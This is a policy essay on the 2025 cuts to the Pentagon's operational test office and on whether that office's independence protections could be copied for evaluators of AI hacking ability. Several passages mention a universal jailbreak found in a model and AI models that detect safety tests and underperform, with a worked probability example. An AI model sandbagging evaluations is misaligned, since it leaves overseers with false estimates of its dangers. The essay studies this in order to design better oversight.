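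The board recommended testing throughout a weapon's development and continually updating assessments of what enemies can do. GAO likewise wanted testers involved when a program first decides how to buy a weapon. It found that the Pentagon's policies for the middle tier and for the ordinary route for major weapons largely lacked such practices. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. As of August 2026, it had not addressed any of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

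Involving testers earlier puts their independence at risk, as GAO noticed in 1997. The Pentagon had begun putting testers on teams with program managers, and one of the office's action officers described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people. Someone who helps plan a program for years may also find it harder to criticize the result. The inspector general suggested making testers nonvoting members of the teams.

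Joining programs early also takes more of the testers' time, and in 1997 some of the office's staff already had more team meetings than they could attend. Hegseth has since cut the office, and then, in a November 2025 memorandum on buying weapons faster, he told the department to modernize its test facilities but also to reduce the oversight of testing.

### Tests against hackers

The office's work has grown since 1983 to include assessing how well weapons and military networks withstand hackers. The testers use red teams, which play the attacker. GAO reported in 2018 that operational tests had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

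Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic. But the tests probably missed a good deal, because the teams had limited time and could not try everything a real enemy might. Programs were also slow to fix problems. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had found.

The office also wrote in its annual report for fiscal 2014 that determined attackers could probably get a foothold in most of the department's networks.

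### The order of May 27, 2025

Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of less than two pages. He wrote that an internal review had found that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department get the best weapons to troops quickly. The office would keep 15 military posts and 30 civilian ones, including at most one senior executive.

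All the cuts were to take effect within a week. Civilians who lost their posts would receive layoff notices and go on leave, and the office's senior executives would go on leave immediately. Contractors would stop work, although the office could request them again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

Hegseth's complaint about extra functions had some basis. The Defense Science Board recounts that the office had gradually taken on more work, including a center that studies countermeasures against American weapons and an international testing program. In 1997, GAO had told the office to set priorities, since one in eight programs on its oversight list was there by choice. But Hegseth did not identify the redundant functions, and a week gave the office very little time to sort them from the ones the law requires.

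He also gave no calculation for the promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Even cutting 96 civilian posts that each cost $250,000 a year would save only $24 million, or 8 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest would have to come from contracts and other spending, which paid for much of the office's analysis.

The Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the review. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross were still asking for the studies behind the cuts and the savings estimate.

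### The reported link to Golden Dome

Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported another motive three days after the memorandum. Several anonymous sources familiar with the decision said senior leaders were frustrated by the office's plans to oversee tests of President Trump's Golden Dome missile shield. The office had recently put the $175 billion project on its oversight list. The sources said this was the final provocation after long-running tension between the office and the armed services, which pressure for quick successes had made worse.

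Hegseth did not mention Golden Dome in the memorandum, and the anonymous sources may have their own motives for their account. The account is plausible, though, because the law requires the director to approve test plans for programs far smaller than Golden Dome. If it is accurate, the office lost most of its staff partly because it did work the law requires.

Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and politically motivated.

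### How many people the office lost

Published accounts differ on the office's size before the cut. GAO's audit counted 126 civilian positions before the memorandum, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. But the positions in GAO's unit-by-unit table add up to 89.

| Starting number | What it counts | Number after the cut | Reduction |
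|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Civilian positions, filled or vacant | 30 | 76% |
| 106 | Civilian positions that were filled | 30 | 72% |
| 89 | Authorized civilian posts in GAO's table of the office's units | 30 | 66% |
| 82 | Civilian employees, in some accounts | 30 | 63% |
| 94 | All staff, including military, as reported by Albon | 46 | 51% |

The 37 posts that separate 126 from 89 may have been held by people who worked at the office but were employed by one of the military departments. Hegseth ordered those civilians back to their departments, but this explanation is an inference from the memorandum. The 82 would fit Albon's total of 94 if 12 of those people were military. Albon's 46 seems to count the senior executive separately from the 30 civilians, whereas the memorandum's numbers add up to 45.

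Counting only civilians makes the cut look larger, because the office kept a group of military staff. None of these figures includes contractors, whose work also stopped.

### What GAO found a year later

By January 2026, the office had regained 15 civilian posts, for a total of 45. GAO published the figures in June 2026.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
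| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber assessment program got back almost all of its authorized posts, but a new hire does not immediately replace someone who has spent ten years studying how to break into military networks. The land warfare unit got back only one of the 15 posts it had lost.

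The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of about 35 percent. The cuts did not cause all of the drop. Employees told GAO that some programs had been cancelled or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. Decisions to end oversight may be sensible, but an office that has just lost most of its staff has a strong reason to make them.

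Action officers told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. The office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields. The officers thought the losses made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls." GAO agreed that the cuts limited how broadly and deeply the office could oversee testing, but it also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

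GAO gave no example of a weapon with such a shortfall, but a year is a short time for one to reach troops, and a case might be hard to find without testing. If nobody tests a radio against a jammer, its failure will not be reported until soldiers lose contact in a battle. The programs that left the oversight list would not make a good comparison group either, since some no longer exist and the office will collect less information about the others.

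The office had handled more programs per person before. In 1997, it had 41 authorized staff for 219 programs, or about 5.3 programs each. In June 2025, it had 45 civilian and military posts for 173 programs, or about 3.8 each. The comparison is rough, because the 1997 figures leave out cyber and other work that the office now does. But it suggests that the sudden loss of experienced people and contractors did more harm than the number of posts.

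### Legal powers without the staff to use them

Hegseth's cuts left the director with the same powers to reject a test plan, send observers, demand data and report to Congress. But using those powers takes people with enough time and knowledge. For example, the director can reject a plan for lacking a jammer only if somebody reads it closely enough to notice that the jammer is missing.

Suppose 20 analysts can each examine six test plans a year closely, and 120 plans arrive. If the secretary removes half the analysts, the office can examine only 60 plans closely. The director could make the other programs wait, which would cause the delays that critics complain about. Or the director could approve their plans after a quick look, and nobody outside the office could tell. The remaining choice is to stop overseeing some programs, but the law allows that only for non-major programs.

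The cuts also made the director's right to data harder to exercise. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the central store of test data, so when the contract work stopped, action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months, even though no official had refused them access. The office lost some of the secure rooms its staff needed for work on classified weapons. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needed its own data store, which would keep working if a contract ended.

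Hegseth's order also replaced the office's deputy directors, who were senior executives, with lower-ranking action officers. According to GAO findings quoted by Senator Warren's office, the deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs and had kept it running through changes of director and administration. A general can more easily ignore a mid-level official than a senior executive, even if the law backs both.

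Staffing alone is not enough either. The office had more than 40 people on staff by 1988, and its reports to Congress were still too favorable.

### What Congress did about it

Congress responded in December 2025 with section 904 of Public Law 119-60, which requires the secretary to ensure that the test office's budget request is "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties and responsibilities" in the law. Congress also wanted the office to have resources to contract with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses.

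This duty protects the office less than it appears to. It covers only the secretary's budget request, and Congress can appropriate less. Even with a sufficient budget, the secretary might not approve particular posts or hire people with the right skills. Most importantly, the official who cut the office also decides what is sufficient, and he said in May 2025 that 30 civilians could perform its core legal duties.

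Warren and Norcross concluded from GAO's audit that the department was not meeting the new requirements. GAO itself had examined the office's capacity but had not ruled on whether the secretary broke the law. That question was hard to settle because the office was still analyzing its workload in June 2026, so there was no agreed estimate of how many people it needed. GAO raised the possibility of strengthening the director's authority over staffing, which would at least give the first say to the person who has to do the work.

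The two lawmakers also asked whether the armed services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to remove from the oversight list. If so, the organizations being overseen would have influenced how much oversight they received.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) addresses the missing deputies in Section 212, headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation." If the final law requires such posts, a defense secretary will no longer be able to abolish them by memorandum but could still leave them vacant. Senior deputies would also be of limited use without enough action officers to read the test plans.

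## Whether the same protections would work for AI cyber evaluators

The argument for copying the Pentagon protections has four premises:

1. Developers can bend the findings of people who test their models for hacking ability.
2. The protections Congress gave the test director reduce this kind of pressure.
3. Weapons testing and AI evaluation are alike in the respects that make the protections work.
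4. A legislature can grant similar protections to AI evaluators.

Each premise can be partly true, in which case lawmakers could borrow some protections and replace others.

Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in print. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), the closest published work, recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies put AI models through both developmental and operational tests, but it doesn't propose giving AI evaluators the test director's independence. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) connects the test office with AI, but it is about testing the military's own systems. Writers on AI oversight more often look to financial auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors. Most of the objections below therefore come from critics of AI evaluation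 in general, or from obvious differences between a weapons program and an AI company.

### Whether developers bend findings

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that outside evaluators could publish their main findings without company editing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that both companies still sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were seeking this control until at least October 5, and one of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said its previous evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they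 learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

A skeptic can answer that developers who are able to influence a finding don't necessarily do so. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a developer making an outside evaluator change a finding about hacking ability, and unfavorable findings are common. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports and classified 211 findings as adverse.

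But published reports don't show how many other reports a developer blocked, and a developer can limit what an evaluator learns without changing a report's text. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim about the version it released.

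The Belfer Center study also suggests that developers often have little need to distort a finding, because they can ignore it. Companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. They may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it. Even so, protecting an evaluator from pressure does not make a developer act on the result, so a law would also need to require the developer to reply.

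### Whether the protections work at the Pentagon

The test office's own history is the best argument against copying it. Its early reports were too favorable, even though the director already had most of the powers the position has today. Nobody has measured the office's overall effect, and Defense Secretary Hegseth removed most of its staff with one memorandum.

Still, the office made the Army run tests that showed a tank was dangerous, and the services' own testers said its backing made it easier to voice unpopular opinions. This supports the narrower premise that the protections reduce pressure from program offices and the armed services, provided the director uses them and the secretary is willing to hear bad news.

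*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, cites a similar arrangement at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. It argues that one kind of independence is not enough, because a checker with its own managers can still run out of money. But NASA's checkers, like the test director, work for the same government as the people they check, while AI evaluators would have to apply their powers to a company they are not part of.

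### A private company in place of a program office

When the test director requests a field radio's repair records, one part of the Defense Department is asking another to share. The program office has no property right in the records and no constitutional right to withhold them. The department is also the buyer, so it can refuse to order more radios. An AI developer, however, can sell its model to millions of other customers if the government rejects it.

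Congress can compel private companies to cooperate, but the Constitution limits how. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, for which the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. But the Court allowed the government to require pesticide companies to hand over data as a condition of selling their products, if the law stated beforehand how officials might use it. An AI law could similarly list the training and test records that evaluators will see and the results they will publish. Publishing secrets that a developer had supplied under a promise of confidentiality would be much riskier.

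The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a hotel must have a chance to challenge a demand for its guest records before a neutral decision-maker. It recognized an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but AI development is probably not among them yet. The Pentagon's test director alone decides which records are necessary, but an AI evaluator with the same right to records would have to let the developer contest a demand before complying.

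Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could serve this purpose. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and the authority would make a final decision. The authority would have to decide within days, or the developer could use the procedure to delay the test until no time was left for it.

Publication raises a smaller problem. A law that forced a developer to publish an evaluator's opinion as the developer's own could violate its freedom of speech. A government office could mostly avoid this by publishing its own report. Congress would have to authorize the disclosures, though, because it can be a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

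Some evidence suggests that control over a test's design achieves little without control over the resources the test needs. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects. Where evaluators designed the test but others controlled the computing, data, funding or access to models, the evaluators had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and most of the projects concern languages and local uses rather than hacking. But an AI evaluator that could approve test plans and had to ask the developer for everything else would be in the same position.

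Government purchases offer the closest match to the Pentagon's situation. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for defense and health. The contract could require access to records, a test plan and an unedited report. This would work for a model that only the military used, but a developer with plenty of other customers could turn down the contract and release the model anyway.

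### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

Congress wrote the protections expecting program offices to want high scores, but an AI developer may want a low score on hacking, or a high one for publicity. Commenting on the publicity around Anthropic's Mythos model, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to announce a bomb and then sell the bomb shelter. Altman was talking about a competitor, but any developer that also sells cyber defense has the same incentive.

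Most of the protections guard against both understating and exaggerating a danger. A rule that nobody may edit the report, for example, is equally useful against either. The main exception is the ban on the contractor's staff taking part in the tests, which would suit a developer that wants a low score.

Unlike a radio, an AI model can also distort its own result if it detects that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize a test, and a model that does may give the answers evaluators expect. An evaluator under no pressure from the developer could therefore still report a score that is far too low.

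Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is dangerously good at hacking. In a sound test, a dangerous model gets a low score 10 percent of the time and a harmless one 95 percent of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10 percent.

Now suppose a dangerous model has a 40 percent chance of recognizing the test and holding back, in which case it always scores low. Its overall chance of a low score rises from 10 to 46 percent, and the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous becomes

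0.23 / (0.23 + 0.475), or about 33 percent.

The evaluator's independence doesn't affect this calculation. A test the model can't distinguish from real work would help, and the Pentagon's experience with operational testing is useful here. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which amounts to an operational test.

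*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends something similar for military AI, including "real-world honeypots" that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. For a hacking test, this could mean a cyber range with years of believable email and employees who log in late. Evaluators could also compare their scores with the developer's internal records, or study the model's internal workings for signs that it had detected the test. Those methods need deep access, which again raises the legal question of what a developer must hand over.

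Some critics would abandon such tests. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that the tests shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. That worry is fair if a developer can treat every failure to find danger as evidence of safety. A separate opinion on whether the test was adequate, like the one the Pentagon's test director gives, is a good remedy. Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid outcome, so that a developer can't improve its result by withholding information.

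### Testing on a two-month schedule

The F-35's formal operational test took almost five years. A leading AI developer releases a new model about every two months, so a test director who spent three months negotiating a plan would approve it after the next model had come out.

The schedule is more manageable than it sounds because copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a missile test uses up a missile. An evaluator with enough computing power can run 59 copies of a model against 59 copies of a simulated network and finish the same day. Suppose a full evaluation takes 30 days and each of five developers releases a model every 60 days. That makes 150 days of testing in every 60-day period, which three teams could handle. The important legal power is then control of the computing budget, in place of the director's power over how many missiles to buy.

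Evaluators would also have to agree on most of a test plan before the model existed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they should start work well before release anyway. Apollo has an interest in the question because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but it points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than outside testing usually happens. A single report at the end of development, like the one required before a weapon enters full production, would miss such dangers.

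### A government that wants to use the model

A military that uses the weapons it tests has a good reason to want accurate results, since its own troops suffer if a radio fails. An intelligence agency that wants to use a hacking model also needs to know how good it is, but may prefer that nobody else find out.

According to Transformer, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The civilian agency that helps defend American networks reportedly had no access. So the government already had an interest in what the model could do and a dispute with its maker, and its network attackers and defenders had different levels of access.

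Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into a common office router through a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about. Telling the manufacturer would protect everyone who owns the router but could keep the intelligence agencies from using the flaw. Those agencies take part in the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and an evaluator inside the executive branch would have to accept the outcome.

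Officials might also use a bad evaluation to punish a developer they disliked. Independence from the state would therefore protect developers as well as the public, and section 139 provides very little of it. A law for AI could keep the testing office out of the defense and intelligence agencies and require that Congress receive a written record of any request from those agencies to withhold or share a finding. These rules would make quiet interference harder, particularly the kind of informal reporting to the White House that CAISI's staff have described, but they would not stop a determined president.

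### Whether a legislature can grant the protections

In 1983 Congress was reorganizing the government, but to give AI cyber evaluators the same protections, it would have to impose duties on companies that can lobby and sue. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Transformer.

Congress could probably give AI cyber evaluators most of the same protections, though it may not do so soon. *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect an agency's head from dismissal, but it leaves Congress free to copy section 139. The EU has shown that a legislature can require developers to open their models to a public evaluator.

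The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In May, the Commerce Department renegotiated a testing deal with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Outsiders couldn't judge what independence the framework gave anyone until officials published it.

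*Who Can Say No?* argues that outside control could start with a contract, without a new law. An evaluator would take a concern to a named senior person at the developer, then to the developer's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The independent body could block any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

A contract protects an evaluator only if the developer signs it, and the developer may later let it lapse. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had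 promised in September. If he is right, no evaluator has a legal right to the rest of the promised access.

### One release under two designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on May 1. In the developer's own tests, the model without safeguards takes over a simulated company network in 30 percent of attempts. The developer believes its safeguards will stop customers from using that ability.

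Under the first design, Congress has created a government office with the test director's powers. The president appoints its head with the Senate's consent, and the developer may not release the model until the head has reported to the commerce secretary and Congress. In March the office approves a plan for 200 attempts with safeguards and 200 without. The developer objects to handing over its training records, and a judge orders it to show them to three named officials. With better tools, the office's testers raise the success rate without safeguards to 45 percent. With safeguards on, the model still completes the attack in 4 percent of attempts.

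The head reports on April 25 that the test was adequate and the safeguards are leaky. The secretary can attach a disagreement but can't change the text. The office must report its findings but can't block the release, so the developer may still lawfully release the model on May 1, though the committees will already have the report.

A White House adviser who wants an American release before a Chinese one could ask the head of an AI testing office to call its test preliminary. The president could dismiss a head who refused, but would have to explain the dismissal to Congress. Recruiting is another weak point, since most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the military's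 use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. An AI testing office with similar shortages would lack the staff to read the training records it had a right to see.

*A licensed private evaluator.* Under the second design, an independent fund assigns a licensed firm to the same model. The firm can pay higher salaries and starts with an experienced team. It runs the same 400 attempts, but it can't go to a judge itself to get the training records, so it asks the licensing agency to demand them. The agency takes two weeks to act. The firm finishes without the records and has to write that it could not rule out a higher success rate.

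No president can dismiss the firm's head, and the firm's license guarantees its right to publish. The White House adviser would have to work through the agency, which could threaten not to renew the license. The developer might sue the firm for revealing secrets. The draft Great American AI Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, as Kalkar and colleagues note, and a small firm would badly need that protection.

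The firm couldn't make the final decision on release either. American courts let private bodies assist an agency, but the agency must keep the authority to make binding decisions about other companies. The law would bar release until the agency had received the firm's report.

| Pentagon protection | Government office | Licensed private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed head; reasons for dismissal | Transfers intact | Fails; rules on revoking licenses would have to replace it |
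| Independence from people who want the product to succeed | Intact against developers, fails against the president | Needs a new legal basis in license conditions |
| Approval of the test plan and number of attempts | Needs a new legal basis, a duty on developers | Needs the same duty |
| Access to records | Needs a new legal basis, with a right of challenge | Needs a new legal basis, and an agency to enforce it |
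| Unedited report to officials and Congress | Transfers intact | Needs a new legal basis in the license |
| Ban on advisers who worked on the product | Transfers intact, with waivers | Needs a new legal basis in the license |
| Ban on the maker's staff taking part | Fails; a duty to help should replace it | Fails for the same reason |
| Tested program pays | Needs a new legal basis, a compulsory fee | Needs the same fee |
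| No full production before the report | Needs a new legal basis, a gate before release | Needs the same gate, with an agency in charge of it |

The protections that transfer intact mostly concern the evaluator's relations with the government. An AI evaluator most needs the protections that govern its relations with the developer, and these require new law.

The government office is better at getting information, while the private firm has more protection from the state. A sensible law could have a public office compel access and receive reports while private teams run many of the tests. A developer would then have to influence two organizations to suppress a result, although an administration that controlled the licenses might be able to suppress one on its own.

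### Auditing the auditors and living with the inspectors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the private firms that audit public companies. The board can examine an auditor's work and fine the firm or bar it from auditing. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards.

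This would add a check on the competence of private testers, which the Pentagon model lacks. But it would leave the basic conflict of interest in place, since companies still hire their own auditors. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they deliberately choose riskier ones. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in a case that included its use of leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. The board also has trouble staying independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chairman in 2021, and the House voted in 2025 to abolish the board. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of accounting standards. An inspector can tell whether an auditor counted the inventory, but evaluators still disagree about how much effort an adequate hacking test requires.

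Resident inspectors solve the problem of access more directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own employees at nuclear power plants. Its rules require a plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access," equivalent to what regular employees have, and forbid it to warn staff that an inspector is coming. Teams of federal examiners also work inside the largest American banks. Amodei cited the banking precedent when he committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its examiners, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR.

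An inspector on site can see a great deal and still fail to act. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been stationed there for years. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had let the plant delay a shutdown partly to spare the owner the cost. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems and had 31 open findings against it when it collapsed in 2023, but they had not pushed the bank hard enough.

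For AI, resident inspectors are a better model than the test director for gaining access to a company's site, because their legal right of entry was designed for a private company that would rather keep people out. The Pentagon law is still the better model for assessing and reporting on tests, because it requires the director to judge whether a test was adequate and gets that judgment to legislators, without others editing it, before a major decision.

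### Evaluators who think like developers

An evaluator can have no financial conflict and still share the developers' view of what matters. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Some evaluators also have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good and have long worried about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

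METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard wouldn't solve this, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

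As developers point out, people who have built these models are well suited to testing them, and section 4171(e) shows how to manage their involvement case by case. But a rule about past employment can't stop evaluators from sharing developers' beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the two groups could form an ideological "monoculture," and compare the problem to forensic science, where honest experts needed safeguards against their own expectations.

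A shared outlook also makes extra evaluators less valuable. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8 percent of cases. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss it in about 10 percent of cases.

The obvious remedy is to choose evaluators who disagree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to host several organizations with different viewpoints and let them report how their conclusions differ. For cyber tests, that might mean pairing an AI safety group with professionals who defend hospital networks. The test office has never had a legal duty to seek out different viewpoints, so section 139 gives lawmakers no model for such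 a requirement.

Developers can influence public evaluators too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluators as both independent and a "constructive partner" to developers. A good partner can get flaws fixed quickly, but after a few years may find it awkward to embarrass the people who fixed them. In a law journal, Abdu and Jacobs make the broader criticism that AI companies describe their tests as standards to make their own expertise look like the legitimate authority. Evaluators who borrow those tests also adopt the developers' assumptions.

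### Harms that nobody has to test

American proposals for licensed evaluators mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic's draft bill used much the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus puts an agenda set by developers ahead of harms that are already common.

The objection is strong in cybersecurity. If criminals used a model for 10,000 break-ins at small businesses, each costing $20,000, the damage would come to $200 million. No single attack would come close to the $1 billion threshold, and even the total would fall short. A model can also do damage by writing insecure code for customers who trust it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities.

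Some of these harms depend more on the customer than on the model. A hospital that connects an AI agent to its patient records needs to know whether an outsider can trick the agent into releasing them, and testing the model alone isn't enough to find out. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have evaluators examine particular uses and require developers to share the necessary technical information.

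There is still a case for a narrow mandate. The Pentagon's test director judges whether a weapon works in combat and leaves its price to others, and the office drew complaints when it took on more. An evaluator asked to cover every harm from job losses to cyberwar would probably test all of them badly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators, rather than evaluators, decide which risks need outside testing. A cyber evaluator could then specialize in hacking, as long as its mandate included small thefts and insecure code as well as attacks on the power grid, and nobody mistook its report for a finding that the model was generally safe.
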